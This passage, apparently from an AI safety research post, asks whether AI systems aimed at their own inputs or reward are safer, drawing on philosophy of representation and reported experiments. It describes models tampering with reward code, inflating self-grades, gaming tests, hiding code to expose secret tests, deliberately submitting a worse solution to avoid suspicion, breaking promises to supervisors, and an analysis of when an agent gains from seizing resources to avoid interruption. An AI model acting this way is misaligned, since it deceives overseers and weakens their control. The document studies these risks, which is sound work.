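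Teleosemantic theories explain representation in terms of biological function. On a simple version, the firing represents whatever the toad's visual system has the function of responding to, and its function is what natural selection favoured it for doing. Many versions also count functions that come from learning. Teleosemantics allows for mistakes, because cells with the function of responding to worm-like objects misrepresent when an experimenter sets them off with an electrode. But it does not solve the distality problem, because the toad detects worms by responding to patterns on its retina, and selection favoured it for doing both.

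Instruments raise the same problem. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of a car's fuel gauge, which responds to both the fuel in the tank and the current in its lead wire. The gauge indicates fuel because drivers read it that way. But this answer can't explain what minds represent, because the driver's own thoughts would then need someone to interpret them, and so on without end.

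### Several routes to one object

The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed a bacterium that is harmed by oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that align it with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide it down to water with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. It is unclear whether the bacterium has misrepresented where the oxygen is or has correctly detected a magnetic field. Dretske accepted that this question has no definite answer for an organism with only one way of detecting something.

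His solution requires more than one route from an object to the internal state. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which produces the same state in its brain. The state can't be about the sight alone or the sound alone, because either can produce it, but both routes start from the snake.

One objection is that the state could represent "a snake-like sight or a snake-like sound", which is still about stimulation. Dretske replied that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat can learn that a certain smell means a snake, no fixed list of stimuli covers everything that might produce the state, but what those stimuli signal, a snake, stays the same. Garson defends this solution. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that the solution seems to deny definite content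 to innate senses, which represent things without having to learn new signs.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, gave a similar answer for beliefs. Almost any stimulation could lead someone to believe that a tuba is present, including a report in any language they understand, so the belief couldn't be about any closed list of stimuli. Ryder notes that this answer doesn't work for hardwired perception, where the list may be closed. He mentions that one could accept that such perceptions are about the activation of sensory receptors. That option would help the safety argument, at least for a simple system with fixed sensors.

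### Means and ends

On Karen Neander's theory, the firing represents the worm because the toad's visual system responds to the pattern on the retina as a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way around. Garson describes this asymmetry in terms of information, with the pattern carrying information about the worm but not vice versa.

Peter Schulte, who developed a rival theory, objected with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Suppose toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. The toads then respond to potassium by responding to red, so Neander's rule implies that they see the insects as rich in potassium. But Neander holds that perception represents surface features such as colour and shape. Her rule therefore seems to place content too far from the toad, which is the opposite of what the safety argument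 needs.

### Constancy and its limits

Schulte's own solution relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to recognise something as the same while the stimulation from it changes. In his example, an object 1 centimetre high takes up 2 degrees of the toad's view at one distance and 32 degrees when it is much closer. The toad's T5(2) cells respond in both cases. No single pattern on the retina is present every time they respond, but the object is, so Schulte concludes that the cells represent the object.

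A long list of retinal patterns would also cover every case. To exclude it, Schulte adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the one least like a list. If several candidates remain, the state represents the most immediate one, which is red rather than potassium in the insect example. Garson objects that the rule against lists is ad hoc and that Schulte's argument for constancy is really Dretske's argument for multiple routes, which does not require constancy in particular. Schulte replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that these criticisms are mistaken and that Dretske's approach is not a workable alternative.

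Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, raises a more serious difficulty by examining how constancy works. He imagines a simple visual system that treats the brightest region in view as white. A white surface reflects all the light that falls on it, and the grey surface next to it reflects half:

| Light falling on both surfaces | Light from the white surface | Light from the grey surface |
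|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The system recognises the white surface in both conditions, although the light from it has halved. It does so by using a feature of the stimulation that has stayed the same: one region is brighter than the other. Because this feature is present whenever the system correctly sees white, selection could have favoured responding to the brightest region just as much as responding to the white surface, and the content is again unsettled.

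Schulte could reply that the surface's colour is a more natural property than a comparison between two regions of light. Balthazar answers that many colours also depend on comparisons, because an electron in a coloured material absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's current energy level and a vacant one. If Balthazar is right, the distality problem remains even for animals with excellent perception, and constancy does not clearly separate grounded systems from ungrounded ones.

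### Three meanings of "ungrounded"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a state has any content from what that content is. So "ungrounded" could mean that a system's states are about nothing, that they are about its inputs by default, or that nothing determines whether they are about its inputs or the world.

The safety argument works only if the system's states are about its inputs by default. If the states are about nothing, the system has no represented goals, not even goals about its sensors. If nothing determines what they are about, we have no more reason to say that the system aims at its inputs than at the world.

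Considering a system without constancy mechanisms helps show which meaning each theory supports. These theories mostly concern animals and people, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that theories in which the environment helps determine content are the right approach for AI, but warns that the existing ones are built around humans. Three more views belong in the comparison.

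The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that without constancies there is no representation, only what he calls registering information. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, agrees about simple organisms. When a bacterium reacts to a magnetic field, saying that it also represents something does not help explain its behaviour.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on how the organism uses it. A frog's signal causes it to dart out its tongue, which succeeds in the normal way only if there is food in front of the frog. The signal therefore represents food rather than light or a retinal image, neither of which would feed the frog. This reasoning doesn't rely on constancy.

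The third view holds that a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical dependence with. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, discuss versions by Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher. Their example is a brain area that seems to represent faces. To use illustrative figures, suppose that when certain cells there fire, a face is present 95 percent of the time, but a particular pattern of activity in an earlier part of the visual system is present 99 percent of the time. If the cells are also more likely to fire when that pattern is present than when a face is, the theory implies that they represent the pattern and not faces.

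| Theory | What a state is about in a system without constancy | Does it support input-directed goals by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Burge | Nothing | No |
| Schulte | Nothing determinate | No |
| Dretske | Unsettled if there is only one route, or the object if the system can learn new ones | No |
| Neander | The object, if selection favoured responding to it | No |
| Millikan | The object, if successful use of the state depends on it | No |
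| Strongest statistical dependence | Usually a cause close to the state | Partly |

Only the statistical theory gives much support to the safety argument, and Artiga and Sebastián present its result as an objection to the theory. The theory implies that people's thoughts about faces are about their own neurons. Missing grounding plays no special role, because the theory gives the same result for a system with excellent senses. The theory also tends to treat a state as being about whatever comes immediately before it. In a machine, that might be an earlier step in its own processing, and a goal about that step would not be a goal about the thermometer or the reward value.

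A theory of what perceptions represent does not also explain what goals represent. On David Papineau's theory of goals, a desire is for the effect that led past selection or learning to favour it. His critics object that a desire for food leads to a series of effects, from bodily movements to eating and absorbing nutrients. A trained greenhouse controller would raise the same difficulty. Training may have strengthened its tendency to run the heater because this warmed the air, raised the temperature reading and increased the reward. Papineau's theory would need a further principle to determine which of these effects is the goal, and the controller's lack of grounding does not provide that principle.

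### Sensors are outside things too

The strongest argument against the second step is that a sensor is itself an external object. The greenhouse thermometer hangs in a particular place at the end of a wire, and it can break. To plan on pressing a hot brick against it, an agent must represent it as a separate object, as Cohen's agent does with the camera. If nothing connects the agent's internal states to particular things outside it, they aren't connected to the thermometer or to the memory cell that holds the reward. So if a system can't refer to diamonds, there is no evident reason why it would be better able to refer to its own sensors.

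None of the philosophers discussed here states this argument in full. Artiga and Sebastián come closest when they point out that cognitive states sometimes represent light, neurons or other parts of the body. A theory of content therefore has to explain how thoughts can be about a retina as well as about a worm.

A state can depend closely on something without referring to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies this point to neural networks, whose internal states may vary with distant objects, nearby causes and background conditions all at once. So a defender can't show that sensors are easier to refer to just by pointing out that the agent's states depend on them so closely.

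 People also learn to refer to chairs long before they can refer to their retinas, although they see every chair by means of them.

The argument counts against an ungrounded agent deliberately planning to tamper with a sensor, but it does not rule out a bare preference for certain inputs. For example, a thermometer's reading of 22 arrives inside the agent, so the agent could favour sequences of inputs containing that number without being able to single out the thermometer.

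### An objective that refers to nothing

The defender can use this limit to give a better reply, which is that an objective computed from inputs needs no reference at all. A program can count the readings that equal 22 and search for the commands that make the count largest, although nothing in it stands for a thermometer, a greenhouse or even a temperature. If a command falsifies the readings, the search may select it. Burge's view of the bacterium supports this reply, since it implies that a system can respond to its inputs in a complicated and useful way without representing anything.

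This reply is correct that a system whose states are about nothing could still behave as if its inputs were its goal. But that behaviour would come from the objective someone gave it, and missing grounding would not explain why it had that objective. A well-grounded agent with the same objective would have the same reason to falsify its readings.

The bacterium also shows that a system can respond to inputs without trying to control them. It follows the magnetic field wherever the field leads, including upwards to its death, but it does not look for magnets or try to keep one nearby. It does not rank one magnetic reading above another. An ungrounded system could also respond to its inputs without ranking them or trying to control them.

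The reply also depends on how well the system can predict its inputs. A simple search might come across a command that falsifies a reading. But finding such commands in unfamiliar conditions, and keeping the readings false for a long time, requires a model of what produces the readings. A good enough model may provide the reference to outside things that the system was supposed to lack.

### A reactor known only through text

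Suppose a language model runs a chemical reactor. Every minute it receives a line of text giving the temperature, and it can send text commands. Its objective is to receive as many lines reading "300 degrees" as possible.

This resembles a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses it to introduce the problem of systems that handle only text. An octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. Bender and Koller's intuition is that the octopus still cannot connect the word "coconut" to coconuts. The reactor agent is in a better position than the octopus, because its commands open and close valves, and those valves affect the next line of text it receives.

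Consider first the case that best supports the defender's reply, in which the agent has learned only that every line reads 300 after it sends the command "hold display". It sends the command and scores a point each minute. To falsify its inputs this way, the agent only needs a connection between one piece of text and another, so none of its internal states has to refer to the display or the reactor.

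Suppose a safety system also cuts the power at 350 degrees, after which no more lines arrive. The reactor is at 330 degrees when the agent freezes the display, and it warms by 4 degrees a minute, so the agent has to open the cooling valve within five minutes to keep scoring. It could do this with an internal quantity that rises from 330 to 334, 338 and so on while every line it receives still reads 300. That quantity now matches the reactor's temperature rather than the current input.

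Williams considers when a match of this kind counts as representation. He gives the example of a rat's place cells, whose connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings and may help it plan routes. He argues that a match alone is not enough, because matches are easy to find. The system must also use the match in a way that explains its success at a task. The reactor agent appears to meet this condition, because it will time the valve better when its internal quantity is closer to the real temperature. If so, an agent with an objective only about text has acquired an internal state that represents something about the reactor.

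Williams also warns that a match with the world may be a by-product of a match with something else, such as a pattern in the text. The agent might have learned only that lines stop arriving five minutes after it freezes the display. We could test this by making the reactor warm by 2 degrees a minute, so that the power lasts for ten minutes. An agent that had memorised the delay would still open the valve within five minutes, while one that had estimated the warming rate from earlier lines could wait longer. This test would rule out the simplest textual explanation but not all of them, because a sceptic could still describe the estimate as a complicated pattern in those earlier lines, much as Balthazar describes constancy as a response to a pattern in the light.

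The agent's history may also matter. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that reference requires both causal links to the world and a history that gives a system's states a function involving the world. Text-trained models have indirect links through the people who wrote the text. But the paper argues that connecting a language model to a robot will not help if the robot's activity cannot give the model's states such a function. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view, which Landau and Keren apply to artificial systems, learning from feedback can supply these functions. The case that a model represents the reactor would therefore be stronger if the model had been trained on the reactor than if it had only been connected to it. A model trained on it could begin with no states about the reactor and acquire them as it got better at keeping the lines at 300, while its objective stayed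 the same.

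## What agents do when they can tamper with their own reward

The reactor agent is imaginary, but researchers have built real systems that could interfere with their own reward. Some tampered with the reward channel, while others only found an unintended way to score.

### A button that relieves every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small neural networks in MiniGrid, a collection of simple simulated rooms. In the DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to get through a locked door and pick up a ball. Finishing a task earns a reward of up to 1, with more for finishing sooner.

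Each agent also has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Every need starts at 0.5 and grows until the agent does something that relieves it. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent gains reward equal to any fall in its drive and loses reward equal to any rise, so its rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Because the drive can't go below 0, no agent can earn more than 0.75 from its needs.

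Metoyer then turned an unused action into a button that set all three needs to 0. The needs are inputs to the reward function, so pressing the button is input tampering. Agents with the button learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents gave up on the task because they failed to learn the best strategy, which was to use the button and still complete the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent that pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task would earn at least 1.46. An agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75, and the trained agents earned about 0.7 in DoorKey.

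The DoorKey agents picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent, and their choices stayed close to random. An agent choosing at random among seven actions would press the button on about 14 percent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 percent when needs grew faster. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to say that the agents failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper.

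He suggests, but has not tested, that the frequent small rewards from pressing the button may keep an agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. A random agent would press the button about 91 times in a full episode, which would keep its needs low and collect most of the available 0.75. Nearly every DoorKey agent with the button reached the goal by chance early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first.

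In one version of DoorKey, Metoyer also charged the agent for each press:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents typically pressed about 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.27. At 0.1 per press, the same behaviour would lose them 2.7, far more than they could gain by relieving the needs. Metoyer wrongly predicted that the agents would keep tampering at this higher penalty. Agents with no needs solved this version in 11 of 20 runs, so a satisfaction signal that the agents could fill themselves was worse than no signal.

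These networks saw a small patch of the room and the levels of their needs, and the experiment didn't require them to represent where their reward came from. Cohen's argument, by contrast, starts with an agent that forms hypotheses about the source of its reward. Everitt and Hutter's diagrams show what an agent could gain by tampering, but Metoyer's agents would have gained more by solving the task. They were still drawn to the button more often than chance would predict when their needs grew quickly. Access to the reward channel can therefore draw an agent away from its task even if the agent doesn't understand the channel and has little to gain from it.

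The needs also led some agents without the button to earn reward in an unintended way. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This didn't involve tampering with the reward channel, and it was a poor strategy. The other two needs went unmet, so in the version with the fastest-growing needs, these agents ended up with between −1.54 and −1.27 from their needs. They earned far less reward than they could have, though an observer might conclude that they were devoted to it.

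### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports an experiment in which the model could set its own reward. Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

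- In the control condition, an external measure of quality determined the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

A short proof shows why the third condition favours cheating. If a top grade always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns at most *r*, giving the top grade is worth at least 1 − *r* more than honest work, however much the agent cares about the future. For a model whose summaries deserve 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8.

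When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Llama's self-grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the grades didn't count. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward accounted for the remaining 0.37. The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can do the task and exploit its control of the reward at the same time.

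The model did not have to break in to control its reward value, because the designers had given it direct control. The self-grading prompt was the same whether or not the grade was used as the reward, so the model could not tell from the prompt that its grade had become its reward. As Turner would point out, training could still strengthen the habit of writing high grades, so the result does not show that the model wanted reward.

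### Loops, buckets and misread tiles

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid puzzles that separate the reward an agent receives from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these puzzles into text. Their prompts gave the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but not the aim or the reward.

Only one of the puzzles, Tomato Watering, lets the agent tamper with the reward channel. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make them all appear watered, which works like a small delusion box. Without training on the puzzle, GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both figures were 5.0. Çağatan and Zhao consider GPT-5-mini's gap consistent with exploiting its observations. But the prompt did not say what earned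 reward, so the gap does not show that the model falsified its view to get more reward. GPT-5-mini also made only limited use of the bucket, since the highest possible reward was about 55.

In the other failures, agents scored in unintended ways. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single tile, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

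Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on some of the puzzles. In Boat Race, the two largest settled into the same loop, with a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. They never tried completing laps, which would have earned a reward of about 50. As in Metoyer's experiment, an easy source of reward kept the learner from finding a better one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix a similar failure in another puzzle, where the agent took a forbidden shortcut.

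Two other cases show that behaviour can be a misleading guide to goals. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent will resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the off-switch for an item to collect and walked into it. In another puzzle, several trained models walked into deadly water. They had apparently confused it with the goal, since both end the episode, and dying early lost them less reward than wandering around.

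### Rewriting the reward function

In 2024, Denison and colleagues tested whether language models that had learned milder kinds of cheating would go on to tamper with their reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly open to gaming, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that some models rewrote that code without being trained to.

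This was reward tampering in the strict sense, but it happened in less than 1 percent of attempts. Retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate it, and neither did training them to be harmless. According to the review, the sequence of tasks was artificial and might not arise in normal training. The experiment shows that models can go from gaming tasks to tampering with their reward, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

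More recent reports mostly describe models that cheat on a test without altering the reward function. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

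Rates of cheating vary widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Little can be learned about tampering in particular from these figures, because Gray Swan counts it together with other shortcuts. In one such shortcut, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

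### Whether a frontier model prefers the score to the task

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models go against what the people they work for want in order to satisfy the grader, the process that scores their work. The grader usually rewards what those people want, so behaviour alone cannot show which of the two a model is following. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards does not work well either, because a capable model may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

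The researchers instead changed what the model believed by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one example, a copy of the model learned that the grader rewards a compact way of writing lists in code, while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies write the compact form shows how strongly the model favors the grader's preferences over users'. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no example to copy.

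The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The models increasingly sided with the grader on coding style as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish a coding task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the reverse.

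| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed about the grader. It tried to do what would score well and did not tamper with the grader or the reward. It would have behaved well in this test if the grader had been honest.

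The result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the model trained to please the grader and the one trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

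They also examined two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with poorly protected tests. Both had learned to edit the test files, and so to tamper with part of the process that determines the reward. On the choice between compact lists and loops, this training raised one model's average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points and the other's from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned to respond to graders in general as well as to edit tests.

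Such a model has to connect what it read about graders with whatever is scoring its current task. This makes it very different from Metoyer's agents, and a poor example of a system whose goals are about reward because that system can't represent anything else.

### How reward-seeking could spread through training

The growing gap in o3 may have to do with how well different lessons carry over between tasks. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in a fraction *p* of its attempts and earns an average reward of *S* when it does. In its other attempts it uses skills specific to the task and earns *L*. Its expected reward is then

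*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

A training method that follows the slope of this reward will raise the log-odds of reasoning about the grader at a rate proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*S* − *L*).

With illustrative values of *p* = 0.01, *S* = 0.6 and *L* = 0.4, this comes to about 0.002 per round. The specific skill also improves, and if *L* follows the same kind of curve, its rate is (1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *L*), or about 0.24. So on a single task, the skill will catch up before reasoning about the grader becomes common.

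Suppose the model trains on 1,000 tasks, and reasoning about the grader carries over completely between tasks while the specific skills don't carry over at all. The combined push towards reasoning about the grader is then about 2 per round, roughly eight times the push on each skill. The model would soon reason about its grader nearly all the time. If it initially did so 0.1 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, it would need about ten times as many tasks for the same initial push.

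These assumptions are extreme. Some honest skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over well, and knowing what a grader rewards is little help to a model that can't do the work.

### How to tell the possible goals apart

A model that follows its grader may want a high score for its own sake, which is a proximal goal. It may instead be a schemer, in Mallen and Shlegeris's sense, with a distal goal to protect. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking and do not try to separate them. The model may also be acting from a learned habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests, without reasoning about reward.

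The model's written reasoning often doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI found that by the end of o3's reinforcement learning, some of this reasoning was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent.

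The LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a prompt that asks for either an odd or an even number, while a stray note indicates that the other kind will earn reward. The late version of o3 often followed the note, sometimes even when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that people would review its reasoning, a threat it dismissed as a bluff. One commenter argues that only a model that cared about immediate reward would reveal itself so carelessly. The author replies that a model with longer-term aims might correctly expect such behaviour to have no serious consequences, and concludes that nobody can currently tell which kind of model this was.

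Changes in cheating are just as ambiguous. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 may have been aiming for a good score from whoever was measuring it, trying to look safe for some later purpose, or taking the line as a sign that the user did not want shortcuts.

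A better test would vary both what earns the score and what it leads to. Researchers could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to train four copies of a model. Two would believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, and two that it rewards honesty. Within each pair, one copy would believe that its score affects its future training and use, and the other that the score is recorded and then ignored. Each copy would then choose between a high score with no later influence and a low score followed by wide use of the model in its present form.

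| | Proximal goal: the score itself | Learned habit, such as skipping hard tests | Distal goal pursued through the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader rewards changes | Behaviour changes with it | The habit continues | Behaviour changes with it |
| The score no longer leads to anything | It still follows the grader | The habit continues | It stops following the grader |
| High score or later influence | High score | Whichever resembles its training | Later influence |

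For example, suppose the gap between finishing and honesty was 78 points when the score had consequences. If the gap was still 75 points when the score had none, that would suggest the model valued the score for its own sake. A drop to 5 points would suggest the model valued the score as a means to something else.

Another variation would let the model edit the stored score after grading. A model whose goal was the score itself would edit it, but a model whose goal was the grader's approval would have no reason to. That approval is a fact about something outside the model, so the goal is less purely proximal than it first appears.

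The test would be hard to run well. A model with a distal goal might doubt the documents and keep pleasing the grader in case the score still mattered, especially if it lost nothing by doing so. Making the model choose between a high score and later influence is meant to address this, because it would have to give up influence to get the high score.

A habit of pursuing reward would be harder to detect if it were general enough. The LessWrong post suggests that a model with a longer-term aim could come to pursue reward as a rule of thumb, because this works so well in training, and rarely think about the aim itself. It would then follow the grader even when the score had no further effect, and the test would wrongly classify its goal as proximal.

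## Does an input-directed goal make power-seeking less likely?

The last two steps of the safety argument apply to any agent with a proximal goal, however it acquired that goal. According to these steps, the agent can control its inputs or reward locally, by acting on a sensor, a wire or a memory cell, and so has little reason to seek power in the world. Psychologists and brain researchers have long studied creatures that control their own inputs, and most of those creatures are very active in the world.

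### Controlling an input through the world

From the 1950s, William T. Powers, a medical physicist who turned to psychology, argued that animals and people control what they perceive by varying their behaviour. A car's cruise control illustrates his perceptual control theory. It measures the car's speed, subtracts it from the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. It can't sense hills or wind, but it makes the engine work harder when the car climbs a hill because the measured speed drops.

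The greenhouse controller can work the same way. If its target is 22 and the thermometer reads 19, the error is 3, and the controller runs the heater until the error is 0. It only compares numbers, but almost everything it does affects the air and the fuel supply. If the grower leaves a vent open on a frosty night, the controller will burn more fuel to keep the same reading.

An input-directed goal therefore keeps an agent's activity local only if the agent has a shortcut, such as the hot brick. A simple feedback loop doesn't plan, so it would never stockpile fuel for the winter. But a planning agent with no shortcut would have the same reason to stockpile fuel as an agent that wanted warm air. Designers who put the thermometer out of reach to prevent tampering also remove the shortcut that step 3 relies on.

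### Why animals do not sit in the dark

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep their sensory surprise low. "Surprise" here means how improbable an input is, given the creature's model of the world. Critics objected that the best way to avoid surprise would be to find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, which animals plainly don't do. Friston, Thornton and Clark debated this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which is written as a conversation.

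Friston answered that darkness is unsurprising only to a creature that expects it. Suppose a bird's model gives darkness at midday a probability of 1 percent. Darkness then has a surprise of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, so the bird will leave the dark room. A cave animal whose model gives it a probability of 99 percent will stay, because the surprise is only about 0.01 bits.

Christopher Thornton, an information theorist, thought this answer made the principle fit almost any behaviour. He imagined four camera robots at a football stadium, all built to minimise surprise. They assign probabilities differently, so they respond differently when they see a pink blob. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. A third prefers checked patterns and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last one recognises a pink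 elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston replied that only one of these models would have the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, but said we would still have to explain how we became such creatures. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the theory needs an independent source of goals, because without one we would sit in the dark until we died. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) describes how to provide one by building an agent's preferences into its expectations about what it will sense.

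The safety argument depends on which inputs an input-directed agent is after, because we can't predict what it will do without knowing them. An animal that needs to sense food and warmth must go out and find them. An AI's target might instead be a number that it can write into its own memory, and it could then stay idle, like an agent content to remain in a dark room. Bach's idle machine is in this position, but someone could still interfere with its inputs.

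### What an agent gains from protection

Consider an agent that has found its shortcut and collects 1 unit of reward per step until somebody interrupts it. The figures are illustrative. At the start of each step there is a 1 percent chance of interruption. Extra resources, such as a spare power supply and a strong lock, would cut this to 0.1 percent. If *p* is the chance of interruption and the agent counts the next *N* steps, its expected total is

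(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)ᴺ = (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ)/*p*.

| Steps the agent counts | Expected total without the resources | Expected total with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 95.1 | 32.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 631.7 | 532.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 999.0 | 900.0 |

If getting the resources meant giving up 1 unit of reward, the agent that counts 10 steps wouldn't get them, but the agent that counts 10,000 steps would, because they are worth about 900 units to it.

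Trying to get the resources might also provoke people to interrupt the agent. Suppose a failed attempt ends the agent's reward immediately. The agent with the 10-step horizon will then try only if its chance of success is above about 95 percent, which is the ratio of the two totals in its row. The agent with the 10,000-step horizon will try if its chance is above about 10 percent. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed, so it may find an attempt worthwhile when a less capable agent with the same horizon would not. If nobody could interrupt the agent, the resources would be worth nothing to it at any horizon.

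It also matters whether the agent can be completely and securely satisfied. A limit on the reward per step is not enough, since the agent in the example already gets the maximum of 1 at every step. If it wanted only one unit of reward in total, the resources would raise its chance of getting it from 99 to 99.9 percent.

The calculation is the same whether the agent earns its units from a forged reading of 22 or from air that is actually at 22 degrees, and it requires no assumption about grounding. Ring and Orseau's survival result and Cohen's argument about competition for energy both describe agents that have long horizons and whose reward could be interrupted by other people or events.

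The content of a goal does matter when nothing threatens the agent. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible could use another tonne of steel even in complete safety, whereas an agent whose reading is already on target could use the steel only for protection. This is the best support for step 4. But a distal goal can also have an upper limit. For example, a controller whose goal is to keep its greenhouse at 22 degrees has no use for a second greenhouse.

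### Why reward-seekers might be safer

AIs with goals close to reward may still tend to have short horizons and modest wants. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen gives three reasons to think so. He compares schemers, which want long-term power, with fitness-seekers, the AIs in the behavioral selection model that aim at reward, deployment or similar success.

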